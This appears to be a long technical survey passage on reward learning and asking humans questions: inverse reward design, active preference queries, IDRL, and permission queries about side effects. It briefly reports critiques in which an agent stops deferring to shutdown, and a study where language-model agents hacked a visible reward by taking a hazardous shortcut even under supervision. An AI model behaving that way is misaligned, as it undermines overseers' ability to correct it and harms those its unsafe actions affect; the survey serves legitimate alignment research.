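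*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites two critiques of this approach. An Arbital article describes the "problem of fully updated deference", in which an agent that has learned everything it expects to learn from people has no further reason to defer to them. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples in which a mistake in the agent's model of the reward removes its reason to obey a shutdown command.

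Designers should aim for agents whose uncertainty matches the evidence, rather than simply making them less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that an agent produces less value if it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. It is hard to check from an agent's own calculations whether its uncertainty is accurate.

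Raiffa and Schlaifer advise testing a prior against imaginary results before relying on it. In their example, someone would bet 3 to 1 that the Democrats will win an election, and an imaginary poll of 100 voters finds only 45 Democrats. With the prior fitted to this person's opinions, Bayes' rule still gives odds of 6 to 4 in the Democrats' favour. If the person would now rather bet against the Democrats, the prior was too strong. The designers of the vase robot could similarly ask what it would do if an owner who is right 90% of the time said that vases mattered. A robot that starts at 0.1% would still take the fast route, so the designers would probably decide that 0.1% was too low.

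Agents can also ask some questions regardless of what they expect to gain, as Plaut and colleagues' agent does. If an agent makes mistakes in 5% of its decisions and a person checks 100 decisions chosen at random, the person has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one mistake. Random checks take little effort and don't depend on the agent's confidence, but they may come too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.

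In later work, Boutilier and colleagues used no probabilities. Their method chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret and keeps asking questions until that regret is low enough. For the vase robot, the worst-case regret is 108 on the fast route and 2 on the slow one. The robot therefore takes the slow route, however little probability it assigns to vases mattering, and asks only if a regret of 2 is too high. This protects against giving a hypothesis too little weight, but not against leaving it out. The method also treats every listed hypothesis equally, so one absurd hypothesis can determine the choice.

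### When every hypothesis recommends the same mistake

Suppose the robot has three hypotheses, under which breaking the vases would lose it 0, 1 or 1.5 points. The fast route then earns 10, 9 or 8.5 points, always more than the slow route's 8. The hypotheses differ about the damage, but the fast route is best under all of them. The robot therefore calculates that asking has zero value, even though the vases are heirlooms and breaking them would actually lose it 110 points.

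A KWIK learner that had to predict the damage would do better here. It would ask because its hypotheses disagreed, and the owner's answer of 110 would show the robot that all of them were wrong. An agent that asks only decision-relevant questions saves the owner's time but loses this chance to discover its error. This could matter often, since separately trained networks, such as the copies of ResNet-50, share many mistakes.

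Designers could have the robot assign some probability to all of its hypotheses being wrong. If it gave a 1% chance to an unforeseen loss of 110 on the fast route, a reliable answer about that route would be worth about 1.1, and it would ask. But almost any new plan could cause a similar loss. If the robot assigned a 1% chance to such a loss for each plan, and asking carried a penalty of 0.5, it would again ask about nearly everything. To avoid that, it would have to assign a chance of less than about 0.5%, or have some way to tell which plans were more likely to cause such a loss.

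## Active inverse reward design

An agent that can't foresee every loss may still recognise which plans are risky if it knows how people arrived at its reward function. Designers usually write a reward, watch how the agent behaves in a few test situations, and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the finished reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as its definition. The reward is good evidence in situations like the tests, but poor evidence in situations the tests left out.

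In the main example, a robot has to cross dirt and grass to reach a pot of gold. The designer, Alice, rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think to penalize lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. If lava later lies on the shortest route, a robot that takes the reward literally drives into it. But the robot would have behaved the same way in the tests with or without a penalty for lava, so the missing penalty is no evidence that Alice doesn't mind lava.

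### Inferring the true reward

Let w̃ be the feature weights in Alice's proxy reward, and w* the weights in her true reward. When the robot optimizes w̃ in the training environment M̃, its behaviour contains a certain average amount of each feature, such as steps on grass. Call this list of amounts φ̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Alice is therefore more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in training scores well under her true reward. The number β measures how reliably she does this, and at β = 0 she picks a proxy at random. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior weight of each candidate w for the true reward:

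P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy Alice could have written.

If the training environment contains no lava, every proxy leads to behaviour with a lava amount of zero. The weight on lava is then multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so it has no effect. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, although it has learned something about grass. Taylor and colleagues wanted this kind of targeted uncertainty from a classifier trained without any images of Soviet tanks under cloud.

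Planning for the average of these rewards would waste that information. If lava is as likely to be good as bad under the prior, its average weight is zero, and the robot drives in as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have a pessimistic robot choose its trajectory ξ, with a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior as its hypotheses:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i w_i·φ(ξ)

A single sampled reward with a heavy penalty for lava is enough to make the robot take a detour. (The rewards also need a common zero point, or the worst case depends on how someone happened to number the features. Setting the average behaviour in training to zero worked best.)

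In simulated grid worlds, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava sensor and saw each square only as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

Agents built on language models can also follow a visible reward even when doing so lowers the intended one. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested such agents in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score for safe behaviour. In one of them, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward but 13.4 on the hidden score, because it took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap. These agents had nobody to ask,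 so the experiment illustrates the problem but does not test inverse reward design as a remedy.

As usual with pessimism, the robot would also avoid good things of a kind it had never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this.

### Questions made of candidate rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) works out how an AI system can ask its designer about the intended reward. In the paper's example, Alice is designing an agent that buys plane tickets. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward penalizes only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She thinks she has finished, but she forgot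 to penalize overnight flights, and the agent buys one next.

Inverse reward design alone wouldn't solve this. The agent could infer from Alice's final reward that the nonstop flight was the best one available, but not how much she minds flying overnight. To find that out, it has to learn how she ranks flights she wouldn't buy.

The system therefore keeps a probability for each possible true reward and shows Alice a small set of candidate rewards. She picks the one that produces the behaviour she likes best in the training environment. The system updates its probabilities with the formula above, except that Z(w) now covers only the candidates in the set, and then chooses another set. Restricting Z(w) also saves computation, because the original requires working out the robot's best behaviour under every possible proxy.

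For the flights, the system offers Alice two candidates that both ignore layovers. One selects a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice would choose the $7 nonstop over either, but she prefers the daytime flight to the overnight one. If those two have the same number of layovers, she must be willing to pay more than $2 to avoid flying overnight.

Since people make mistakes, the answer changes the probabilities but doesn't make the system certain. Suppose the system thinks Alice would pay either nothing or $3 to avoid an overnight flight, with equal probability, and β is 1 when rewards are in dollars. If she would pay $3, she picks the daytime flight 73% of the time. If she would pay nothing, she picks it 12% of the time. After she picks the daytime flight, the probability that she would pay $3 rises from 50% to 86%.

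Having Alice choose from small sets of rewards can eventually reveal more than having her choose from one large set. If she never made mistakes and always chose from the same ten rewards, she would pick the same one every time, so the system could learn only which of the ten was best. If she instead compared them two at a time, the system could learn their complete order, which has 3,628,800 possibilities.

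### Choosing the next set

The system picks the set Q whose answer should reveal the most about the true reward r*. It measures this by the mutual information between r* and w, the candidate Alice picks:

MI(Q) = H[w | Q, D] − E[ H[w | Q, r*] ]

D is the earlier questions and answers, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how unsure the system is about what Alice will pick. The second is how unsure it would be, on average, if it knew her true reward and the only uncertainty left came from her own inconsistency.

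For the two flights, the first term is 0.98 bits and the second is 0.68, so the system expects to learn 0.30 bits. If both candidates had led to the same flight, Alice would have had no basis for choosing between them, and both terms would have been 1 bit. The system would have learned nothing from her answer, even though the answer was completely unpredictable.

Checking every possible set takes too long, because 100 candidates give about 75 million sets of five. Mindermann and colleagues instead build each set one candidate at a time, always adding the one that raises the expected information most. Building a set of five this way takes about 500 checks.

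Like Shannon's measure, which Howard criticized, this criterion ignores whether an answer would improve a decision. Suppose the system thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer an aisle or a window seat, and that there is a 5% chance she refuses to fly overnight. If her answers are error-free, asking about seats provides 1 bit of information and asking about overnight flights provides 0.29 bits, so the system asks about seats. But if the airline assigns seats at random, that answer is useless, while the answer about overnight flights could prevent a purchase Alice would hate. (Criteria that target the agent's policy can avoid this problem.) The formula also doesn't specify when to stop asking, because questions can keep providing information after the best action is clear.

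### Feature queries

It can be hard to choose between two rewards that differ in many ways. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also let Alice set the weights of one or a few features while the system fixes the others. For example, she could move a slider for "overnight" and see which flight the agent would buy. The system chooses which features she sets and what the fixed weights are, to make her answer as informative as possible. The fixed weights matter because they determine which flights she compares.

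Alice sees only rewards that are weighted sums of features, but her answers can reveal a true reward that isn't one, because the likelihood depends only on the behaviour that each candidate produces. Suppose she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight, but $15 to avoid both together, because she hates spending the night in an airport. One candidate reward leads the system to buy a $6 overnight flight with a layover, and another leads it to buy a $16 daytime nonstop. If Alice picks the second, avoiding both problems must be worth more than $10 to her. The separate penalties add up to only $8, so her choice reveals an interaction between the features that neither linear candidate can express.

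### Experiments with a simulated designer

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, the agent chose from 100 flights, each described by 20 random features. In the other, it moved around a 10 by 10 grid containing 20 objects, with "hot" ones to approach and "cold" ones to avoid. The features in this task were the agent's distances to the objects. In most experiments, the system started with a million equally likely candidates for the true reward. It asked 20 questions about one training environment, then planned with the average of its remaining candidates in 100 new environments.

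Full inverse reward design, in which the designer chooses from all possible proxies, did better than small sets on the first question, but small sets overtook it after as few as five questions, even when the system chose them at random. This comparison used 10,000 candidates because the full method was too slow for a million. Choosing more informative sets improved the results further, and building them one candidate at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets. Feature queries worked well with only one free weight.

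The method also succeeded when the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of interactions between features. But when the system wrongly assumed a linear reward, it became confident and then performed badly in the new environments. So without realizability, lower uncertainty did not show that the system had found the right reward.

All these experiments used a simulated human. The simulation chose its answers with the same formula and the same β that the system used to interpret them, so the system had a perfect model of how its designer made mistakes. The simulation could also handle long lists of options without difficulty, which Mindermann and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

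The number of questions was as low as twenty partly because the set of candidate rewards was small. An answer with five options carries at most 2.3 bits, so finding one reward among a million takes at least nine such answers. If each of the 20 weights could be any whole number from −9 to 9, it would take at least 37. With 2,000 features, it would take at least about 3,700. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) likewise gives a bound on the number of preference questions that grows in proportion to the number of reward terms times a logarithm. That is far fewer questions than asking about every outcome would take, but a reward covering most of what people care about could still need a great many. An agent that only needs to choose well may not have to learn every weight.

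### When the training environment lacks a feature

The flight agent can't learn how Alice feels about a feature that none of the training flights has, however many questions she answers about those flights. If none of them involves changing airports, for instance, the weight on changing airports cancels out of every likelihood, just as the weight on lava did. Her answers then carry no information about that weight, so the system has no reason to ask about it. The agent can still be cautious about flights that do involve changing airports, because it is still uncertain about the weight.

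In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes a new environment in which it expects the designer's next reward to reveal the most about the true reward. The designer then watches how the robot would behave there and revises the reward. The most informative environments tend to be ones where the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, so they often expose mistakes in the current reward. The robot searches for these disputed inputs in simulation, before it can do any harm.

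He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that has to change lanes around two other cars and two traffic cones. With a simulated designer, their method found better rewards than proposing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Some useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road where the current reward still caused a crash.

They also ran a study in which 14 robotics experts from their own institution designed rewards over four rounds. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, when the robot chose environments for how informative they were. In several of the proposed environments that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the seven rules used to count violations, although in some it narrowly avoided a collision.

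This approach can reveal that Alice forgot lava only if the simulator includes lava. He and Dragan say that the approach works best when the environments available during development cover everything the robot will meet later. The system can add a missing feature and reinterpret all the earlier rewards, but only after the designer notices that the feature is missing.

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the agent collects several environments it has met in actual use into a batch, and the system chooses one set of candidate rewards for the whole batch. The person then picks the best candidate for each environment separately. Until the agent has learned the reward, it plans cautiously, for example by subtracting the variance of a state's possible rewards from their average.

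In simulations on 12 by 12 grids, the version with a single training environment got close to the best possible behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. With batches of ten environments, one set of candidates was enough, but it required ten answers, one for each environment. Batches of five took 15 or 30 answers, depending on how often the environments changed. When Liampas added new features with each batch, the system needed about 40 answers to reach the best behaviour. A program that knew the true reward gave the answers here too.

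Liampas also tried to save effort by collecting a single answer for the whole batch, but the system never settled on a reward. A candidate can be the best in one environment and the worst in another, so one overall choice is ambiguous. The cautious planner also suffered from "blindness to success", meaning that the agent tended to stay near its starting point and ignore the goal while it was very uncertain. Because the batches come from real use, the agent meets each new feature before anyone has answered a question about it. An agent that often enters new environments would therefore need to keep planning cautiously and asking questions indefinitely.

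### Evidence from people

Real designers have used the inference behind these methods successfully. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) asked people to write a separate reward for each environment, then combined the rewards with the formula from inverse reward design. Across a grid world and a robot-arm task, this took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments, and the combined rewards led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the grid world, however, participants were shown the intended behaviour, so the study didn't test whether they would have thought of it themselves.

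People may choose badly if they see only the candidates' formulas. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, chose between reward functions. Sometimes they also saw a score for how well each function's ranking of behaviours matched a person's. Seeing the score raised their success rate by 41%, where success meant picking a function that led to good behaviour. This supports showing Alice which flight the system would buy under each candidate, rather than a list of weights.

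When the reward is simple, a system can learn it by asking people to compare only a few pairs of behaviours. The system in *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) samples several plausible rewards, finds the best behaviour under each, and designs an environment in which two of these behaviours differ informatively. In a study with 25 people, after six answers per task, the learned reward had a median correlation with the true reward of 0.97 for carrying a cup across a table and 0.78 for a delivery route. A method that used random behaviour in random environments reached 0.75 and 0.57, though only the difference for the delivery route was statistically significant. The rewards had four and five features, and the researchers had told the participants what to prefer.

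The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* aims its questions at neglected features. It keeps what it learned about the features a person taught well, starts afresh on the neglected ones, and uses a language model to estimate which features are irrelevant. In simulations, this improved the reward by 13% on average after five questions. In a study with 12 people, telling them which neglected feature to concentrate on also helped. But in simulations with only one neglected feature, such instructions helped at first and then made the results worse, because the answers revealed how people felt about that feature alone and the robot still had to learn how much of the others they would give up for it.

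## Choosing questions that separate good policies

A question like the one about Alice's preferred seat can reveal a lot about a reward without affecting the agent's choice. An agent can avoid such questions by asking only about differences between the policies that might be best.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm, IDRL. In their example, a robot has only four moves to collect food for a person in a small grid with walls. It doesn't know which foods the person likes, but it can ask for ratings. The grid contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and a method that tries to learn the reward equally well everywhere would ask about all four. But only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple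 and the corn.

How many questions the robot can skip depends on what it can do. With a few more moves, it might reach any two of the foods, and then all four ratings could affect its choice. With enough moves to collect everything, it wouldn't need to ask at all, because in this example more food is always better.

### From sampled rewards to a question

The expected return of a policy π is G(π) = f·r, where r lists the reward of each state and f lists how often the policy visits it, with later visits counting for less. A robot that is uncertain about r is also uncertain about G(π), and Ĝ(π) denotes its belief about G(π).

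IDRL first samples several rewards from the robot's belief and finds a good policy for each. These policies are the candidates, Π. It then picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain:

(π₁, π₂) = argmax over π, π′ in Π of H[ Ĝ(π) − Ĝ(π′) | D ]

Here H is entropy and D is the earlier questions and answers. Finally, it asks the question q whose answer y should reveal the most about that difference:

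q* = argmax over q of I[ Ĝ(π₁) − Ĝ(π₂) ; y | q, D ]

I is mutual information. The robot updates its belief with the answer and repeats the process. When it stops asking, it plans with the average of the rewards it still considers possible.

Suppose one route collects the cherry and the apple, and the other collects the cherry and the corn. The robot's beliefs about the ratings are independent and normal, each with a variance of 1, and the person answers without error. The return of each route then has a variance of 2. Asking about the cherry would halve both variances, but both routes include the cherry, so the difference between their returns would still have a variance of 2. Asking about the apple would reduce the variance of the difference to 1, so IDRL selects that question. If the robot could ask the person to compare the apple with the corn, one answer would be enough to choose the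 route.

Lindner and colleagues considered having the robot ask the question that reveals the most about which policy is best. The robot would then have to keep a probability for every possible policy, and it might use questions to distinguish policies that are almost equally good. Working with differences in return between policies avoids both problems.

The two formulas only approximate the value of an answer. Suppose the robot expects route A to beat route B by 20 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and to tie with route C, with a standard deviation of 3. The first formula selects A and B because their difference is more uncertain. But A is almost certainly better than B, so learning their exact difference would be worth almost nothing, while learning the difference between A and C would be worth about 1.2 points. IDRL usually avoids this mistake because B would be the best route under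 very few sampled rewards and would rarely become a candidate.

Sampling can also miss an unlikely but important hypothesis. If a reward that penalizes broken vases has a posterior weight of 1%, a set of three samples includes it about 3% of the time, and a set of 200 includes it about 87% of the time.

### A better policy without a more accurate reward

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with simulated answers. In two of their tasks, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program rated short clips of its behaviour. The table gives the regret of the learned policy after 20 ratings.

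| How the system chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Largest expected improvement on the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, with candidate policies updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions for their information about the reward worked no better than choosing them at random. IDRL did far better than either, though the reward it learned was not more accurate overall. IDRL first asked about clips near the starting point, then about other parts of the corridor as the robot learned to move. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor, including parts that were irrelevant to the robot's next improvement.

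IDRL asks fewer questions but uses more computation. It took about 40 hours on each corridor task, compared with two or three for the other methods. Updating the candidate policies only once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one, but regret rose, as the table shows.

IDRL's advantage was also smaller in a simple driving simulator, where it did only slightly better than the method that maximized information about the reward. A version with neural networks learned eight standard movement tasks from 1,400 comparisons. On average it found good policies sooner than the other methods, but on a few tasks, including one with a running robot called HalfCheetah, it did worse than asking random questions. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of this variation came from which clips were available to ask about.

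### Showing people the costliest confusion

An earlier method also looks at behaviour instead of weights. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, have the robot show a person two paths, P and Q, each of which is the best path under one plausible set of weights. Suppose the robot settles on P but the person's true weights are w_Q. The regret r(w_P, w_Q) is then the cost of P divided by the cost of the best path, with both costs calculated from w_Q. The robot picks the pair that maximizes

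P(w_P) · P(w_Q) · [ r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P) ]

It therefore asks about two paths that are both likely to be right and would be costly to confuse.

Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car. The errors in the weights varied smoothly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few distinct groups. Most differences between weights did not change how the car drove.

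In another simulation, a robot crossed a building with 18 areas that its user wanted it to use or avoid. It found the best path in nearly every trial after five answers to maximum-regret questions. When the questions were chosen to maximize information about the weights instead, its path was still about 15% worse than the best one on average after eight answers. Neither method learned the weights well. The two methods led to equally good paths on the simplest driving task.

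Maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer, because the two paths usually differed a lot in cost. On the simple driving task, the simulated user had a 94% chance of picking the better path, compared with 84% with the other method's questions. As the vase example showed, an answer quickly loses value as it becomes less reliable. But the robot has to find the best path for every set of weights it considers, and the method handles only comparisons between complete paths.

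### Rewards that are equivalent in behaviour

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences between rewards matter. The designer supplies a function f(R, R′) that measures how closely two rewards agree, for example on how they rank a set of behaviours. The system then asks the question that should leave its remaining hypotheses in the closest agreement:

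q* = argmax over q of E_y E[ f(R_w, R_w′) | y ]

Here w and w′ are two sets of weights drawn independently from the belief the system would have after the answer y. If all the remaining rewards rank the behaviours the same way, the system has nothing to gain by asking, even if the weights are still uncertain. Doubling every weight, for instance, leaves every ranking unchanged. Information about the weights is a special case in which f measures only how certain the system is of them.

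This method doesn't have to find the best policy for each reward, but someone has to choose the behaviours on which f compares the rewards. Ellis and colleagues recommend taking these behaviours from the setting where the system will be used, even if the questions come from a different one. In one experiment, the questions concerned one model of robot arm, but the system had to learn a reward for feeding a patient with a different model. In another, the system learned a standard of good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum.

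In these experiments and a third with artificial data, their method did up to 85% better than choosing questions to maximize information about the weights. The tests used simulated preferences and measured how closely the learned reward matched the true one, but not how well an agent would behave after planning with the learned reward.

### Asking which side effects are acceptable

Sometimes a robot knows its goal but not what it is allowed to change on the way. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Two slower routes require opening a door and moving one of two boxes, which may contain something fragile. A longer route goes around the boxes but still through the door. The robot treats anything it doesn't have permission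 to change as off limits.

A side effect is relevant if the robot's best plan would cause it under some combination of permissions. To find these effects, the robot first plans as if it could change anything, and finds that this plan would dirty the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet off limits, and keeps ruling out different combinations of the side effects it has found until no combination leads to a new one. In this example, it finds the carpet, the door and two boxes. A third box and another door are irrelevant because the robot would leave them alone whatever the user allowed. In the worst case, each additional relevant feature doubles the number of combinations the robot has to plan for, but here it could skip 11 of the 16.

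If the user will answer only one query, about at most k features, the robot asks about the k features with the smallest maximum regret. Maximum regret is the most the robot could lose, under any set of permissions, by asking about those features instead of a different k. In 1,500 simulated grids, choosing the query this way helped most when there were many relevant features and the robot could ask about only a few.

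That method assumes the robot already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same three researchers, covers a robot that has no safe plan and must find one, or establish that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Suppose there are two routes through the same door, and one also crosses a carpet while the other also requires moving a box. There is a 50% chance that the user will allow the robot to use the door, and a 60% chance each for crossing the carpet and moving the box. If the robot starts with the permission it is most likely to get, it asks 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the door, it asks 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

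In these methods, a poorly chosen question can waste the user's time or leave the robot with a slow route, but it can't cause unwanted changes to the features on the robot's list, because the robot changes those only with permission. Features missing from the list don't have this protection. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the robot learns nothing about one feature from permission to change another, so the user may have to answer separately about every carpet.

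### Learning where the policy may be wrong

A person can also answer by demonstrating a task, and the system can choose the situation in which the demonstration starts. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out that once a system knows one action is better than another, it may not need to know how much better. Their criterion, PAC-EIG, therefore measures the expected information about mistakes in the system's current policy.

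For each situation and each alternative action, the system considers three possibilities: the alternative is no better than the current choice, it is better by less than ε(1 − γ), or it is better by at least that much. ε is the total loss the designer will accept, and γ is the discount applied to each later step. If ε is 1 and γ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, because a loss of 0.1 at every step adds up to at most 1 after discounting. The system asks for the demonstration that should reveal the most about which possibilities are true. Bajgar and colleagues prove bounds on the expected number of demonstrations, the first such bounds to allow for errors in them.

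A poorly chosen criterion for selecting questions can stop a system from learning anything. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Bajgar and colleagues, tested a system that requests demonstrations wherever the person's actions are hardest to predict. One corner of the test grid was a jail that nobody could leave. Every action there was equally pointless, so the simulated person acted at random, and the system kept requesting demonstrations from the jail. The paper's own method, which maximized information about the reward, led to better policies than the alternatives tested, but the grid had only three unknown rewards, so there was little irrelevant information to collect.

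*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends active learning from demonstrations to larger problems, including Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. There, choosing demonstrations by information about the reward or by the risk of regret worked much better than choosing them at random, but the results don't show which criterion is better.

Near the end of learning, questions that maximize information about the reward can also show the person poor suggestions. According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), the most informative comparisons are between behaviours that the robot currently rates as equal, and once its estimate is nearly right, such behaviours tend to have almost no reward. Tung and colleagues and *Asking Smarter Questions* still choose questions by how much they would reveal about the weights, which is reasonable for a robot that will reuse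 the same reward in other tasks.

### Questions that matter in the next environment

If the food robot moves to a grid where it can reach the pear, the question it skipped becomes relevant. A robot that has stopped asking would plan with its initial guess about the pear. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL aims for a good policy in a single environment and may not be the best way to learn a reward for use in others. The method in *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) is even narrower. It selects the reward labels that most improve a policy and never learns a reward function that could be used elsewhere.

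A robot can postpone a question without losing the chance to ask it later. Suppose there are 100 foods, five chosen at random are relevant in each environment, and the robot remembers every rating. It asks five questions in the first environment and, on average, only 0.4 in the fiftieth. After 14 environments it has asked about roughly half the foods, and after 100 environments about 99 of them. Asking only about relevant foods therefore saves many questions if the robot works in a few environments, but almost none if it works in a hundred. The savings last longer if some foods are rarely relevant. If each environment brings new foods, the robot will always have more questions to ask.

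Asking in advance is worthwhile mainly when the person may not be available later. Suppose an answer is worth nothing today but has a 30% chance of being worth 10 tomorrow, and asking always subtracts 0.5. If the person will be there tomorrow, the robot should wait and ask only if the answer turns out to matter, which reduces the average loss from asking to 0.15. If the person won't be there, or the robot will have to act tomorrow before anyone can reply, it should ask today, for an expected gain of 2.5.

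Lindner and colleagues suggest accounting for future needs by learning a reward that leads to good policies over a distribution of environments. The value of a question about the pear would then be proportional to how often the pear was likely to matter. Ellis and colleagues' method can already do something similar if the designer supplies behaviours from the environments where the system will work.

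Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environments in which a person demonstrates the task. They aim to learn a reward whose worst result across a given set of environments is as good as possible. The system first cycles through the whole set to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that would provide the most information in directions where it has little so far. This method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn an equally transferable reward.

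Villin and colleagues also prove that, after n rounds of demonstrations, the worst shortfall across the set shrinks roughly as 1/n, however many environments the set contains. But this applies only after the first phase, and their bound on the length of that phase grows with the number of environments, though a much shorter first phase was enough in their experiments. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the person gives.

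How well a reward transfers also depends on the features. When Wilde and colleagues moved their simulated car to new traffic situations, the error in its original path predicted the error in its new paths well, with a correlation of 0.92, while the error in its weights had a correlation of only 0.28. So a car that had learned to drive well in one situation usually drove well in others, even if its weights were wrong. For the robot crossing a building, neither error predicted the error on new routes, because each weight concerned a single area and a new route could lead through areas the robot had never asked about.

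Planning for more environments makes more features relevant, until the robot has to learn nearly the whole reward. Someone also has to choose which environments to plan for. A robotics laboratory can vary the position, weight and friction of the objects a robot handles, but designers may not be able to list the situations that a very capable agent will create.

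## Questions about rules and features that settle many cases at once

A robot that has to learn nearly the whole reward needs answers that each cover more than one case. In the earlier example, a person approves a plan only if it meets certain conditions from a list of 20. The learner has 1,048,576 hypotheses, one for each possible set of conditions. If it asks whether each condition matters, 20 answers identify the right set.

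Waiting for disputed plans to turn up takes much longer. If ten of the conditions matter and a random plan meets each one half the time, the person approves only one plan in 1,024, and the learner has to see about 5,000 plans before it knows the rule. If the plans arrive in the worst possible order, a learner that isn't allowed to guess needs exponentially many questions.

Asking about single plans works just as well, however, when the learner can choose the plans. It can describe a plan that meets every condition except one, and if the person approves, that condition doesn't matter. Twenty such plans identify the rule. No other series of yes/no questions can reliably identify it in fewer, because 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288 hypotheses. In this example, the learner needs fewer questions because it can choose them, whether they concern features or single plans.

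Feature questions also avoid the need for an example plan that fails exactly one condition. Such a plan may be impossible, or too odd for anyone to judge, like the random pixels in Yudkowsky's version of the tank parable. Feature questions can also be open-ended. The answer "Only the budget, the deadline and the noise matter" picks out one of 1,140 possible sets of three conditions, so it carries about ten bits of information.

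Answers about features also help when the rule is more complicated than a list of conditions. If the label depends on three known features in some unknown way, the learner has only eight combinations to ask about. With ten features there are 1,024 combinations, and with all 20 there are about a million, which is the full table.

### Labelling words instead of advertisements

Druck, Settles and McCallum, in *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, tested feature questions on a program that sorts the words in apartment advertisements into fields such as rent, utilities and contact details. People usually train such a program by labelling every word in a set of ads. Here the program could ask what a word generally indicates, and a person might reply that "call" indicates contact details. Training then adjusted the program until it assigned most appearances of "call" in the unlabelled ads to contact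 details. One answer replaced a separate label for each appearance of the word.

In trials with real users, saying what a word indicates took about four seconds, and labelling one word inside an ad took 0.7 seconds. Druck and colleagues used these times to simulate ten minutes of work. Questions about words led to 74.6% accuracy on the ads, compared with 57.9% for labelling whole ads. Ten minutes is enough to label only about seven ads. Labelling 22, which would take half an hour at that speed, gave 66.1%. On a second task, splitting research references into fields such as author and book title, questions about words led to 88% accuracy, compared with 83% for labelling whole references.

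Here too, the choice of questions mattered. When the program asked about the most frequent words in the references, it reached only 79.8%, worse than with labelling whole references. It did best when it asked about fairly common words in places where the label was uncertain. The simulated user always gave the right answer, but three real users also got better results from labelling words.

### Asking people why

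In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added a second question to the usual comparison between two behaviours. Their system shows a person two ways of driving and asks which is better, then asks which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for the preference. The comparison provides at most one bit of information, and the choice among seven features can provide up to 2.8 more. Choosing a feature is also easier for the person than setting its weight, as in the feature queries of Mindermann and colleagues.

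The system assumes that people tend to name the feature that accounts for most of the difference in reward:

P(f | w) ∝ exp(β w_f · |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|)

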